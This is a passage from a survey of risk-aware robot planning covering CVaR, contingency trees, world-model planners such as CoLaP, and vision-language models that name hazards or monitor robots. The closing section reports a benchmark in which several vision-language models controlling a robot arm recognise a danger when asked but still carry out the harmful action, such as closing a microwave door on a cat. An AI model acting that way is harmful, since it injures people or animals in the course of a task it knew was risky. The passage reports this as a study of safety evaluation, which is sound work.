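RCSP applies CVaR to what may happen next. A robot may also be unsure what is true now, for example whether the boards under its feet are rotten. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR to that uncertainty. An ordinary POMDP planner averages the cost of an action over all the states in the robot's belief. Theirs averages over only the worst fraction:

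c_α(b, a) = CVaR_α of c(x, a), with the state x drawn from the belief b

Future costs still enter as an ordinary expectation:

value of the plan = c_α(b, a) + γ × expected value from the next belief onwards

where γ discounts later costs. If the robot gives rotten boards a 1% probability and a step onto them costs 500 minutes, a step that otherwise costs 10 counts as 108 at α = 5%.

Only the cost calculation changes, so engineers can keep their existing planner. The usual alternatives require a new one. Using CVaR of the total cost requires tracking the whole distribution of total costs. *Iterated CVaR* considers only the worst fraction α of next beliefs at every step, and its error bounds grow by a factor of 1/α per step. At α = 10%, they grow by a factor of ten billion over ten steps.

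Pariente and Indelman prove that in their method the error from sampling future beliefs does not depend on α. The planner represents its belief by a set of sampled states, called particles, and calculates the CVaR from them exactly. A second bound, in which the factor 1/α appears only once, covers the gap between the particles and the true belief. Together, the two bounds limit how far the planner's estimate can be from the plan's true value. The bounds hold if the robot's models of motion and sensing are correct and it has enough particles. The number needed grows with 1/α², and the experiments used 200, fewer than the theory requires. With 200 particles drawn in proportion to their probability, a hidden danger of 1 in 1,000 would be missing from the set 82% of the time.

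The tests used four simulated worlds, with 500 episodes per planner and α at 10%. In a chase game, two areas gave a reward of 10 nine times in ten and a penalty of 90 otherwise, so their average was zero and an ordinary planner had no reason to avoid them. It spent 4.03 steps per episode there, compared with 0.04 with the new cost and 0.02 for a planner using iterated CVaR. In all four worlds, penalties in dangerous places occurred 10% to 20% of the time, so the tests show how the planner treats a danger it can easily sample.

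Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that the method can underestimate risk that builds up over a trajectory because it evaluates each step's tail separately. For example, suppose a robot can take one of two routes, each crossing ten heaps of rubble. On the first, each heap independently has a 10% chance of delaying the robot by 10 minutes. On the second, there is a 10% chance that all ten heaps are loose; otherwise all are firm, and the robot finds out which at the first heap.

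Without discounting and with α at 10%, every heap on the first route counts as 10 minutes, for a total of 100. On the second route, the first heap counts as 10. After it, there is a 10% chance of 90 more minutes of delay and otherwise none, which averages 9 minutes and brings the total to 19. The planner therefore chooses the second route. But that route has a 10% chance of a 100-minute delay, while the worst 10% of trips on the first route average only about 28 minutes. The method ranks the two routes in the wrong order for anyone who worries about the mission as a whole.

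### Rough ground

Off-road, a rock that is harmless when approached from one side can burst a tyre when approached from the other. In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict this difference. The network uses a three-dimensional scan of a patch of ground to produce a smooth function that maps any angle of approach to the probabilities of eight levels of tyre deformation. For each candidate path, the planner multiplies the CVaR of that distribution by the vehicle's speed and adds the result to the path's cost. The vehicle can then steer around a dangerous rock, approach it from a safer side or slow down.

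In a simulated boulder field 40 metres across with 1,500 obstacles, the vehicle reached its goal undamaged from 91 of 100 starting points. A version that ignored the angle of approach succeeded from 73, as did a planner that judged rocks by height. Both drove faster, but lowering their speed limit raised their success only to 79 and 75, respectively. The version that ignored the angle also used CVaR, so the improvement over it came from predicting a better distribution. The experiment does not compare CVaR with the mean.

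On a real wheeled robot, the method chose the safer of two paths in all five trials, while the height-based planner took the risky one in three of five. The risky obstacle existed only in the robot's map, to avoid damaging the robot. Dong and colleagues also assume a map made in advance, and they can measure tyre deformation only in simulation.

### The same futures, scored by the mean and by CVaR

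Chowdhury and colleagues compared two planners more directly, giving both the same sampler, eight futures per plan and the same estimate of the time needed to reach the goal. One planner minimized the mean over all eight futures, and the other minimized the mean of the worst two (CVaR). Over nine tasks, the mean planner succeeded in 60.0% of episodes and the CVaR planner in 58.1%. The CVaR planner did slightly better on the thin ice (99.5% against 98.5%) and the cracked floor (79.0% against 76.0%). Compared with the mean planner, it did worst on a task where a pusher can fall into a pit (36.0% against 44.5%).

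Each figure for a single task comes from 200 episodes, and most of the differences are small enough to be chance. The result shows that extra caution does not automatically help once a planner can predict the hazard and counts it as the loss of a whole episode. The comparison leaves open which rule is better for rare disasters, because these hazards struck in half of typical crossings and the mean already included several falls. The success rate also counts a fall as no worse than arriving too late.

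In another test, Chowdhury and colleagues removed model error by using the simulator itself to plan, with 64 futures. When they scored futures by distance to the goal, the agent fell through the ice in 17.0% of episodes using the mean and 4.0% using CVaR. But on a task where one of two doors is locked at random and a switch shows which, CVaR lowered success from 87.5% to 55.0%. Scoring by expected time to the goal, without a risk measure, gave 100% success on the ice and 87.0% at the doors. In these tasks, a score that described the loss properly helped more than applying CVaR to a poor score.

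### When caution stops the robot

Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the objection to extreme caution with a car that would never leave the garage because its only goal is never to crash. Robots in crowds show a milder form of this problem. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot surrounded by people stops or barely moves because it rates nearly every available action as risky.

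Pariente and Indelman measured how caution affects performance in a task where a robot pushes an object past an obstacle. Their cautious cost function reduced collisions from about 2.8 to 1.7 per episode, but the robot reached the goal in only 27% to 33% of episodes, against 64% to 68% with the ordinary cost function. They attribute the low success rate to the choice of α and expect intermediate values to complete more tasks but allow some more collisions. Iterated CVaR, another cautious approach, reached the goal in 71% of episodes with 2.2 collisions per episode when used with one of the two planners they tested. This was better than the ordinary cost function on both measures, but with the other planner iterated CVaR was worse on both.

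The worst-case rule is especially likely to make a robot freeze when the futures come from a learned model. Han and Zhu argue that one noisy rollout can decide a command's score, so the robot brakes or makes long detours even though most plausible futures are safe. They chose CVaR because it stays sensitive to the tail without depending on a single sample. This requires enough samples, because with eight rollouts a 5% tail contains only the worst one and the two rules give the same score.

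Hard limits cause a different kind of freeze. If the floor has a 1% chance of collapse and the detour a 0.8% chance, a cap of 0.5% leaves the rescue robot with no permitted route, even if the building is on fire. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots moving through crowds. Its planner treats safety margins as preferences while it searches, so it always finds some path. It then checks that path and a set of fallback manoeuvres against error bounds before the robot moves. It adjusts these bounds to recent errors in its pedestrian predictions, so the margins can narrow when the predictions are good. In simulation and on a four-legged robot, it balanced safety, success and speed better than the methods it was compared with.

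Other researchers try to keep the robot out of places where it would freeze, by predicting where the crowd will close in or by rewarding the robot for acting early. It is uncertain how well this works in denser crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations neither report how dense their simulated crowds were nor test densities beyond those used in development.

Some excessive caution comes from ignoring the harm that delay can cause. The detour has looked safe so far because its only modeled outcome was a 20-minute trip. If the person the robot is looking for has a 2% chance of dying in the extra 10 minutes, and the team counts that death as at least as bad as losing the robot, the detour has the worse tail. Expected cost, CVaR over the worst 5% and a 1% cap on the probability of either disaster would then all favor crossing the floor.

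## How can a plan keep different responses ready for different futures?

So far the rescue robot has had to choose between the floor and the detour before setting out. If it can test the floor when it gets there, it can wait until then to choose. A *contingency plan* is a plan whose later actions depend on what the robot observes on the way. For example, the robot might drive to the edge of the floor and tap it, then cross if it sounds solid or take the detour if it sounds hollow.

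*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), a paper on maintenance robots on the Moon, describes two ways to handle unknown facts such as the strength of a floor. Some planners work out a response to every possible observation before the robot moves. Others assume a value for each unknown and replan when an observation contradicts it, much as FF-Replan does with the results of actions. But if a planner assumes the floor is solid, it has no reason to include a step for tapping it, so the robot may never make the observation that would correct the assumption.

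### A shared start

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, review planners that prepare for several futures at once. Such a plan starts with a shared trunk and then splits into branches, one for each future. Let *uₖ(b)* be the command at time *k* in future *b*, and let *τ(b, b′)* be the first time at which the robot's observations can tell futures *b* and *b′* apart. The plan must satisfy

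uₖ(b) = uₖ(b′) for every k < τ(b, b′)

The robot must act the same way in two futures until it can tell them apart. Without this rule, the planner would send the robot across in the futures where the floor holds and have it take the detour in the others, as if the robot knew beforehand which future it was in.

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second, 40 metres from a crosswalk where a pedestrian is standing at the kerb. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for three seconds and still stop in time. If the pedestrian's intention will be clear by then, the car can hold its speed during the trunk, with one branch that continues and one that brakes. A fixed sequence of commands that is safe in both futures would have to stop the car even if the pedestrian stays on the kerb. If the intention will only be clear after four seconds,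 the car has to slow down during the trunk.

The planner therefore needs to estimate when the futures will become distinguishable. Zheng and colleagues explain that splitting the plan too early is unsafe, because the car may commit to a branch before it knows which one applies, while splitting too late makes the car overcautious, because it has to stay ready for conflicting futures for longer. Some planners split when the predicted futures have moved far enough apart. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) instead calculates how long the car can postpone the decision and still continue safely in every future.

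### From alternative paths to trees

*Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) describes an early planner of this kind. The planner prepared several paths, all with the same first segment, for a car driving close to vehicles with unknown intentions.

*Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to trees. Model predictive control means replanning after each short stretch of a plan. This version lists a few things another driver might do, such as keeping a steady speed, slowing down or changing lanes, and builds a tree of the other car's possible futures. It then finds a matching tree of motions for the robot. The probability of each branch depends on the robot's planned motion, so the planner can account for how other drivers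 react to it. Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated overtaking and merging, and on a four-legged robot walking near another that the planner did not control.

The trees grow quickly. With four possible behaviours and three points where the plan can split, one other car has 64 possible futures, and two cars have 4,096 between them. *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) uses graphics processors to handle larger trees. Engineers can also prune branches, but Zheng and colleagues warn that this may remove critical scenarios. If engineers prune the least likely branches first, rare disasters will be among the first scenarios removed.

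Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *LookOut*, kept the number of futures small by training their prediction model to generate futures that require different responses from the car. This is close to Ma and colleagues' idea of consequential branches, which change the decision. LookOut then picks a shared action for the next second by minimizing

worst cost of that action in any future + Σ (probability of each future) × (cost of the best continuation in it)

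A collision within the first second counts in full, however unlikely it is. Later dangers count only in proportion to their probability, so the car doesn't brake hard for an unlikely event that it can still respond to later. But this means an unlikely disaster after the first second counts for little, even if no continuation can prevent it.

LookOut collided in 7.93% of simulated driving scenarios, compared with 12.80% when Cui and colleagues replaced its contingency planner with one that commits to a single long path. It also made more progress along its route with the contingency planner. All the reported collision rates fit a test of 164 scenarios, which would mean 13 collisions instead of 21, so some of the difference could be chance. The collision rate was 10.98% without the training that favoured futures requiring different responses.

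More recent planners have changed how the futures are generated and when the plan splits. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a generative model to produce a short shared segment and several longer continuations. Zheng and colleagues point out that *CoPlanner* always splits at the same time and gives every future the same weight, so a future with a 1% chance of happening counts as much as a common one. *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (2025) keeps several possible destinations within reach and gives up one at each split.

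Road users may also reveal their intentions at different times. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins et al., 2026) therefore lets a plan split several times. In 100 simulated encounters between three agents, the success rate was 94% with several splits, compared with 66% with a single split. The paper's new solver also reduced planning time from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per decision by working on the futures in parallel.

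Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, describe a robot arm that must stack blocks in a given colour order but can't see the colours at first. Its plan includes looking at a block and then continuing according to what it sees. For driving, where planning must be faster, they assume that the true situation will become clear after a fixed time whatever the car does. That may be reasonable for a pedestrian about to cross, but under this assumption there is no benefit in planning actions to gather information. Both versions suit problems with a moderate number of possibilities that someone can list.

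### When is it worth looking first?

Chowdhury and colleagues illustrate the value of a test with two doors that lead to the same goal. Each route takes 10 steps, in the same units of time as their ice example, and one of the doors is locked at random. An agent that picks the locked door needs 8 more steps to reach the goal through the other. Guessing therefore takes an average of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps.

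A switch shows which door is locked, and visiting it adds 2 steps. The agent can then go straight to the open door, for a total of 2 + 10 = 12 steps.

A planner that searches for a single fixed sequence of actions can't find this advantage. It would have to choose a door before the agent had seen the switch, so the visit would only raise the average from 14 steps to 16.

Looking first doesn't always save steps, though. If the agent knows the left door is locked with probability *p*, going straight there takes 10 + 8*p* steps on average. Visiting the switch is worthwhile only if *p* is above 25% and the right door isn't a better guess.

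For the rescue floor, the test has to be very reliable. Suppose one floor in 100 is too weak to cross, and a perfect test identifies it. The robot then takes the detour once in 100 trips and crosses on the rest, so the average trip takes 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 10.1 minutes plus the time for the test. Always taking the detour would take 20 minutes, so the test is worth doing if it takes less than 9.9 minutes.

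If the test misses one weak floor in ten, however, it isn't worth doing even if it takes no time at all. The robot would still fall once in 1,000 trips, and the average would be

0.99 × 10 + 0.009 × 20 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 20.08 minutes,

slightly worse than always taking the detour.

Branching helps only if the robot also learns, before the irreversible step, something that changes what it should do next. Chowdhury and colleagues consider a plan that splits when every future is either already in an irreversible outcome or in the same safe state. They prove that, with accurate predictions and enough samples, such a plan is no better than the best fixed sequence. After the split, no action can undo the irreversible outcomes, and the remaining futures all need the same actions.

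### How CoLaP builds a branching plan

Chowdhury and colleagues' planner, CoLaP (Contingent Latent Planning), uses LeWorldModel unchanged, although that model's predictions fall into the mean trap by averaging the possible outcomes. CoLaP adds a sampler, a new score and a way to branch.

The sampler is a small network that computes a correction from LeWorldModel's prediction and 16 random numbers. Different random numbers produce different corrections, so the agent can stay safe on the ice in one future and fall in another. CoLaP feeds each corrected prediction back into LeWorldModel to predict the next step. It normally simulates eight futures for each plan.

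The sampler's training loss is called the *energy score*. If *z* is what really happened next, and *s* and *s′* are two independent samples, the loss is

average distance from s to z − ½ × average distance from s to s′

The first term rewards samples that are close to the real outcome, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other. To see why this prevents averaging, suppose the outcome is a single number, 1 if the agent is safe and 0 if it has fallen, and the ice breaks half the time. A sampler that always returns 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, because it is always off by 0.5 and its samples never differ. A sampler that returns 0 half the time and 1 otherwise is also off by 0.5 on average, but its samples differ from each other by an average of 0.5, so its loss is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

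This advantage almost disappears when falls are rare. If the ice breaks once in 100 crossings, a sampler with the correct odds has a loss of 0.0099, compared with 0.01 for one that never shows a fall. The extra training sequences from risky moments give the sampler more examples of crossings but don't change how often those crossings fail.

Chowdhury and colleagues train the sampler on 5,000 episodes that were not in LeWorldModel's training data. LeWorldModel can memorize what happened in its training episodes, so its errors there are too small, and a sampler trained on them would underestimate how much outcomes vary.

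### Why the way back must cost more

CoLaP scores each future by how many steps the agent would take to reach the goal. It adds the steps spent during the plan to an estimate of the steps still needed when the plan ends. Another network provides this estimate by learning a function *d(x, y)*, the fewest steps needed to get from state *x* to state *y*.

Training pushes *d* upwards for random pairs of states but limits it to about 1 for states that follow each other directly in a recording. The network's structure also ensures that a direct route is never longer than one through an intermediate state. Together, these make *d* approximate the length of the shortest route in the recordings. No recording shows a fallen agent getting back up, so its estimated distance to the goal can rise to about 50 steps, where the training objective levels off. CoLaP can therefore learn that a fall is irreversible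 without anyone labelling it as a failure.

This only works if *d(x, y)* can differ from *d(y, x)*. Falling through the ice takes one step. If the way back also had to count as one step, the distances would satisfy

d(fallen, goal) ≤ d(fallen, ice) + d(ice, goal) ≤ 1 + d(ice, goal)

An agent that fell when it was five steps from the goal would then seem to be at most six steps away, even though it can never reach it. With eight futures and no branching, the agent reached the goal in 88.9% of episodes over four hazard tasks when it used the asymmetric score, compared with 61.1% for a symmetric score and 61.9% for LeWorldModel's original distance score.

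### Grouping futures by what the agent will observe

For branching, each candidate plan contains a main sequence of actions and an alternative. All eight futures follow the main sequence for the first one or two steps. CoLaP then sorts them into two groups by how similar their predicted observations are, and each group either continues with the main sequence or switches to the alternative:

value of the plan = ⅛ × Σ over both groups of min(total time with the main sequence, total time with the alternative)

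In the locked-door example, suppose the main sequence visits the switch, and each door is locked in four of the eight futures. If CoLaP separates the two groups correctly, each group takes its open door, and all eight futures take 12 steps. If CoLaP instead chose a door separately for each future, it would assign different doors even when the agent had not seen the switch. The planner would then wrongly calculate that the agent could always take the open door in 10 steps, and would never send it to check the switch.

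The agent carries out only the first two steps of the main sequence, then plans again from a new observation. It never directly follows the alternative sequence, which CoLaP uses only to work out that visiting the switch is worth the time. CoLaP splits its plans after one or two steps, so it doesn't count the value of information that would arrive later.

### How well it worked

Over nine simulated tasks, CoLaP reached the goal in 66.8% of episodes, compared with 45.4% for LeWorldModel's published planner using the same world model. The locked-door task accounts for almost 8 of the 21 percentage points between them, because the published planner never succeeded there and CoLaP succeeded 71.0% of the time. CoLaP was best or tied for best among ten methods on all six navigation and reaching tasks. With a different world model, it averaged 63.3% over the nine tasks.

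The table shows the results when Chowdhury and colleagues removed parts of CoLaP. They tested it on the four hazard tasks that a planner predicting only one future could solve almost every time when the hazard was off.

| Planner | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete CoLaP | 91.4% |
| Without branching | 88.9% |
| With one predicted future | 70.1% |
| With the original distance score | 63.4% |
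| Without any of the three parts | 55.4% |

Increasing the number of futures from eight to 16 or 32 lowered the average slightly, to 90.4% and 87.9%. Branching had little effect with eight futures, as expected, because the hazards in these tasks occur without warning.

Branching looks more useful than this in the nine-task results, where the same planner without branching averaged only 60.0%. Chowdhury and colleagues state that the planner without branching used eight futures, but its results on the four hazard tasks are identical to those they list elsewhere for 32 futures. With the eight-future results from the ablation, its nine-task average would be about 63.9%, and branching would add 2.9 points instead of 6.8. Their comparison between the mean and CVaR uses the same figures for the mean, so those two planners may have used different numbers of futures.

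The locked-door task is a better test of branching. When the planner used the simulator itself instead of learned predictions, branching raised success from 59.0% to 87.0%. The agent visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes with branching and never without it.

The benefit was less clear with learned predictions. CoLaP succeeded in 71.0% of locked-door episodes, even with twice as much time per episode as in the simulator test. A planner without branching that used LeWorldModel's dropout predictions reached 68.5%, and the difference could be due to chance. CoLaP succeeded in only 56.0% of episodes with the other world model.

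CoLaP did poorly at moving objects. When a robot arm had to carry a cube past a hole, CoLaP succeeded in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 32.5% for the best policy trained directly on the recordings. The arm fills most of the image, so LeWorldModel's compressed state barely changes when the cube moves. When a pusher had to move a block around a pit, CoLaP succeeded in 13.5% of episodes, compared with 37.5% for LeWorldModel's published planner, which pushes the block straight across. The safe route first takes the pusher away from its goal position, and CoLaP looks only five steps ahead, so it rarely completes the route.

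Even with the hazards switched off, a planner that predicted a single future never succeeded with the cube and succeeded with the block in only 19.5% of episodes. Better handling of risk can't make up for this inability to do the task.

### What changes when the hazard is rare?

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested failure rates other than 50% on two of the hazard tasks, without retraining CoLaP. When crossing the ice failed 75% of the time, CoLaP's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than that of a planner that predicted a single future. When crossing failed 25% of the time, the advantage was 7.5 points. They did not test rarer hazards. If the ice broke once in 100 crossings, a planner that always crossed would fall in about 1% of episodes, so even a perfect planner could improve the success rate by only about one point.

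CoLaP might not avoid such a hazard even with perfect predictions, because it minimizes the expected time to the goal, and a fall counts as no more than the 50 steps of an episode. If the ice breaks one time in 100, crossing it averages 10.4 steps, compared with 20 for the detour. CoLaP should take the detour only if the ice breaks more than one time in four.

Engineers could count a fall as 10,000 steps instead, but they would also have to deal with false alarms. CoLaP treats a state as a trap when the recordings seem to contain no way out. Two recordings rarely contain exactly the same state, so the network has to generalize about which states connect. If it failed to connect an ordinary corner to the rest of the building, a higher limit could make that corner look as bad as losing the robot. The score also measures only time, so it would not penalize a robot for injuring someone if the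 robot still arrived on time.

Training data would be another obstacle. In one of the robot-arm tasks, the arm broke in 21.6% of the recorded episodes, or roughly 2,000 of the 10,000 used to train the world model. Breaking an arm in a simulator damages no hardware, but no rescue team could collect such data with real robots.

Some of the driving planners avoid the problem with the score by requiring a safe continuation in every branch of the plan, even one with a probability of 1%. A rescue robot planning this way could not cross the floor unless it could first test the floor and still turn back. But as Zheng and colleagues note, these planners protect only against the futures they include as branches, so the plan must include the possibility of a weak floor before the robot arrives.

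## Can vision and language models name the dangers worth simulating?

In the systems described so far, engineers listed the futures a plan must cover, or the planner sampled them from a world model that may leave out accidents. A vision-language model (VLM) is another possible source of these futures. It has learned from a vast range of text and pictures, so it may be able to name a danger that never appears in the robot's own recordings.

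### Dividing the work

Ma and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model (VLM) to propose what could go wrong, a planner to propose actions, and a world model to simulate the consequences. When a car approaches a parked van, the VLM might propose that a pedestrian is standing behind it. The planner then proposes keeping speed or slowing down, and the world model predicts whether the car could still stop in each case. The VLM has a time limit, and a fast controller keeps the car under control while the VLM runs.

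None of this gives the probability that a pedestrian is there, which has to come from observations or from a well-calibrated predictive model. Ma and colleagues warn that "generability is not credibility". A video model can produce a convincing film of a child running out from behind any van, but the film is not evidence that a child is there.

On the rescue floor, for example, the detour is better if the chance of collapse is 1 in 100 and crossing is better if it is 1 in 10,000, but a simulated collapse looks the same in both cases.

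A robot can also simulate only a limited number of futures. Ma and colleagues propose always keeping the most likely future as a baseline and using the remaining simulations for credible alternatives that could change which actions are safe. Each alternative needs support from current observations, calibrated uncertainty, a still-valid record of an earlier incident, or a limited variation on the present situation. Sagging boards, for example, would be a reason for the rescue robot to simulate a collapse. The robot should also record which futures it considered, what supports them and what it still doesn't know.

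Ma and colleagues have not built such a system. Others have built parts of it.

### Imagining several actions before taking one

*ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a planner with simulations of what its actions would do. For a robot arm, the planner proposes several next actions, such as grasping a bowl from different sides. An image generator, GPT-image-2.5, draws the scene as it should look after each action. A verifier compares the pictures with the instruction and discards the unpromising actions. The planner can extend the remaining sequences by another action or stop. The arm carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and then the planner starts again.

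Chen and colleagues tested this in 800 simulated episodes of tabletop tasks with changed instructions or swapped objects. Their system's average success rate was 70.5%, compared with 61.1% for HarnessVLA, the system they built on, which acts without first predicting the results. The improvement ranged from one percentage point in one group of tasks to 27 in another.

On questions that an agent can answer only by exploring a scene, ParallelWorld did better than step-by-step exploration in 26 of 28 categories. In these tests, however, it used the simulator itself to look ahead, so its predictions were exact.

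In a smaller test with 30 episodes per method, success varied with the number of imagined actions. The arm succeeded in 7 episodes without imagination, 3 when the planner always compared two actions, 11 when it always compared four, and 22 when it chose the number itself. Letting the planner choose took an average of 40 minutes per episode, compared with 7 minutes without imagination.

Each branch in ParallelWorld is a different action, and in the arm experiments the system predicts only one picture per action. To include a danger named by a VLM, it would need at least two pictures for the same action. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that generated images may not capture the physics of contact, which determines whether a board breaks under a robot's foot.

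### Learning when to look ahead

ParallelWorld looks ahead at every decision. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* tested nine models that could choose whether to look ahead. The four agent tasks included crossing a frozen lake with holes and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The world model was a copy of the task environment, so its predictions were accurate.

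Even so, access to the tool raised average success for only two of the nine models, GPT-5 (from 47% to 48%) and GPT-5-mini (from 41% to 43%). Six models did worse. Llama-4-Maverick used the tool in 99.6% of cases, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in only 21%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average performance dropped on every task.

Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others used the tool to confirm a guess rather than to compare several possibilities. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

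Training can also help. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single model that proposes a move, draws the result and uses that drawing to choose the next move. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban is a good test of irreversible outcomes because a box pushed into a corner stays there. The researchers trained Agima on puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four, showing it the real board only once every five moves. Agima solved 40% of the four-box puzzles, compared with 2% for a version trained to choose moves without drawing the results.

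Agima's success fell to 1% when the researchers replaced its drawings with grey images, so it relied on the drawings' content. In Pacman, it succeeded in 37% of games with its own drawings and 81% when it received the true next frames, so prediction errors prevented more than half of its possible wins.

The researchers also taught Agima two ways to compare futures. In *counterfactual branching*, it follows one plan but tries alternative moves at some steps and rejects those that go wrong. In *forward thinking*, it imagines complete plans and compares them. The table shows success rates when Agima had to plan the whole game without seeing the real board again.

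| Test | One imagined plan | Counterfactual branching | Forward thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban with delayed dead ends, 2 boxes | 22% | 30% | 60% |
| Same, 4 boxes | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Sokoban with critical single moves, 4 boxes | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Pacman traps, small grid, 4 pieces of food | 22% | not tested | 54% |
| Pacman traps, larger grid, 8 pieces of food | 5% | not tested | 12% |

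The Pacman traps show why complete plans can help. If Pacman collects the nearest food first, he can't escape the ghost on the way to the rest, even though that choice looks safe because the ghost is far away. An agent that imagines both orders can see that it should start with the more distant food.

Finally, the researchers trained Agima with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. Before this training, the first plan had failed in 32% of the cases where Agima imagined a second one. Afterwards, Agima imagined a second plan only when the first had failed.

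This saves effort in Sokoban, where the same push always has the same result, but it would be dangerous on the rescue floor, because the first imagined crossing would nearly always be safe and the agent would then stop imagining more.

### From a named hazard to a region to avoid

Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, use a VLM's warning without simulating the accident. They give the VLM, GPT-4o, a photograph and an instruction for a robot arm. It can reject the task, for example if someone asks the arm to put a metal cup in a microwave. Otherwise it lists pairs of objects that should not be in a certain position relative to each other. For "move the cup of coffee next to the laptop", it returns the cup, the laptop, the danger of a spill and the instruction to avoid the space above the laptop.

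Another model outlines the laptop in the photograph, and a depth camera turns the outline into a cloud of points in space. The program extends these points upwards into a pillar, counts the points in each small cube of space and smooths the counts. This gives a density ρ(x) at every position *x*, which the program converts into

Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

ρ_ref is the density at the edge of the danger zone, and κ controls how far the zone's influence extends. Γ is 1 at the edge, below 1 inside the zone and above 1 outside it. If κ is 1 and the density at a point is twice ρ_ref, Γ is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so the point is inside. The program calculates Γ at several points on a box around the cup and uses the lowest value to steer the arm away.

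In simulation, the arm completed its task without entering a danger zone in 81.4% of runs with the method and 51.7% with ordinary collision avoidance. The whole improvement came from three tasks with a preventable hazard, where the method averaged about 66% and ordinary collision avoidance about 3%. On a real arm, the method succeeded in five of five runs with the laptop and four of five with a dripping steak, while ordinary collision avoidance succeeded in one of five with each.

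The VLM also rejected all 96 runs of tasks that were dangerous no matter how the arm moved, and it rejected none of the 183 runs that it should have accepted. When it had the photograph but not the predefined set of responses, it wrongly rejected 127 of those 183.

The same set of responses made some other models miss more hazards. Gemini 3.1 Pro's miss rate rose from 0.7% to 23.6%, but GPT-4o's fell from 25% to 7.5%. With GPT-6, the method missed 3.8%.

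The tests used only nine kinds of scene, and the program can express only five spatial relations, such as "above" and "between". The risk field also doesn't represent how likely an accident is or how much harm it would do. A very unlikely spill therefore blocks the same space as a likely one, and the planner can't weigh the risk of a spill against the length of a detour.

### Noticing danger in time

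*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs can detect danger in recordings from moving robots. The 34,912 camera frames came from three sources: a robot among people indoors, a TIAGo robot among indoor obstacles, and a robot in outdoor crowds. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families, labeled each situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The researchers varied the number of recent frames from 2 to 32 and tested each model with and without information about the robot's movement and distance from obstacles.

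Qwen achieved the best accuracy, 73.4%, but labelling every frame safe would have scored 71.6%. No configuration recognised more than about 15 of the 1,419 unsafe frames (1.06%). With 32 frames of history and no other information, Qwen recognised none of the unsafe frames and 31% of the potentially unsafe ones. Adding the movement and distance data raised the share of potentially unsafe frames it recognised to 50%.

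The labels may be part of the problem. The researchers defined "unsafe" by contact or by distance, with limits between 35 and 60 centimetres depending on the recording, but did not give the models these limits. A model could therefore recognise that someone was close and still choose the milder label.

The milder label can still be useful, because Farooq and colleagues count a prediction of "potentially unsafe" as a warning. The warning has to come early enough for the robot to react and brake, with some margin. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs one second to brake. If reaction time and margin add another second, a warning 1.5 seconds ahead is too late. They found that Qwen was the most accurate classifier, but InternVL was better at early warning in several configurations.

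*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also scores the timing of warnings. Its 438 videos show household robots doing something dangerous, and annotators marked the point of no return in each one. A warning earns full marks only if it comes after the first visible sign of danger and at least 200 milliseconds before the point of no return. Pu and colleagues found that VLMs often overlooked important objects, misjudged timing and struggled with physical cause and effect.

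They also built a monitor that combines two models. A small model checks one frame per second, or five when it suspects danger, and sends doubtful cases to a larger one. The small model can still stop the robot while the larger one is working. This would suit the division of labour that Ma and colleagues propose, because a hazard has to be named before the robot acts.

### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

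A model can recognise a danger when asked about it and still cause the accident. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested this with 91 dangerous and 12 safe household scenes in a simulator. In one scene, a cat sits in the path of a microwave door that the robot is told to close. None of the dangerous tasks could be completed safely, so the robot should have refused them.

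Chang and colleagues had twelve VLMs control a robot arm by choosing simple movements. They also showed the models the same scenes and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
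| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |

In the remaining episodes, the robot neither refused because of the danger nor caused harm, usually because it failed at the task. Three other models caused harm in less than 17% of episodes, but mainly because they could rarely carry out the instruction.

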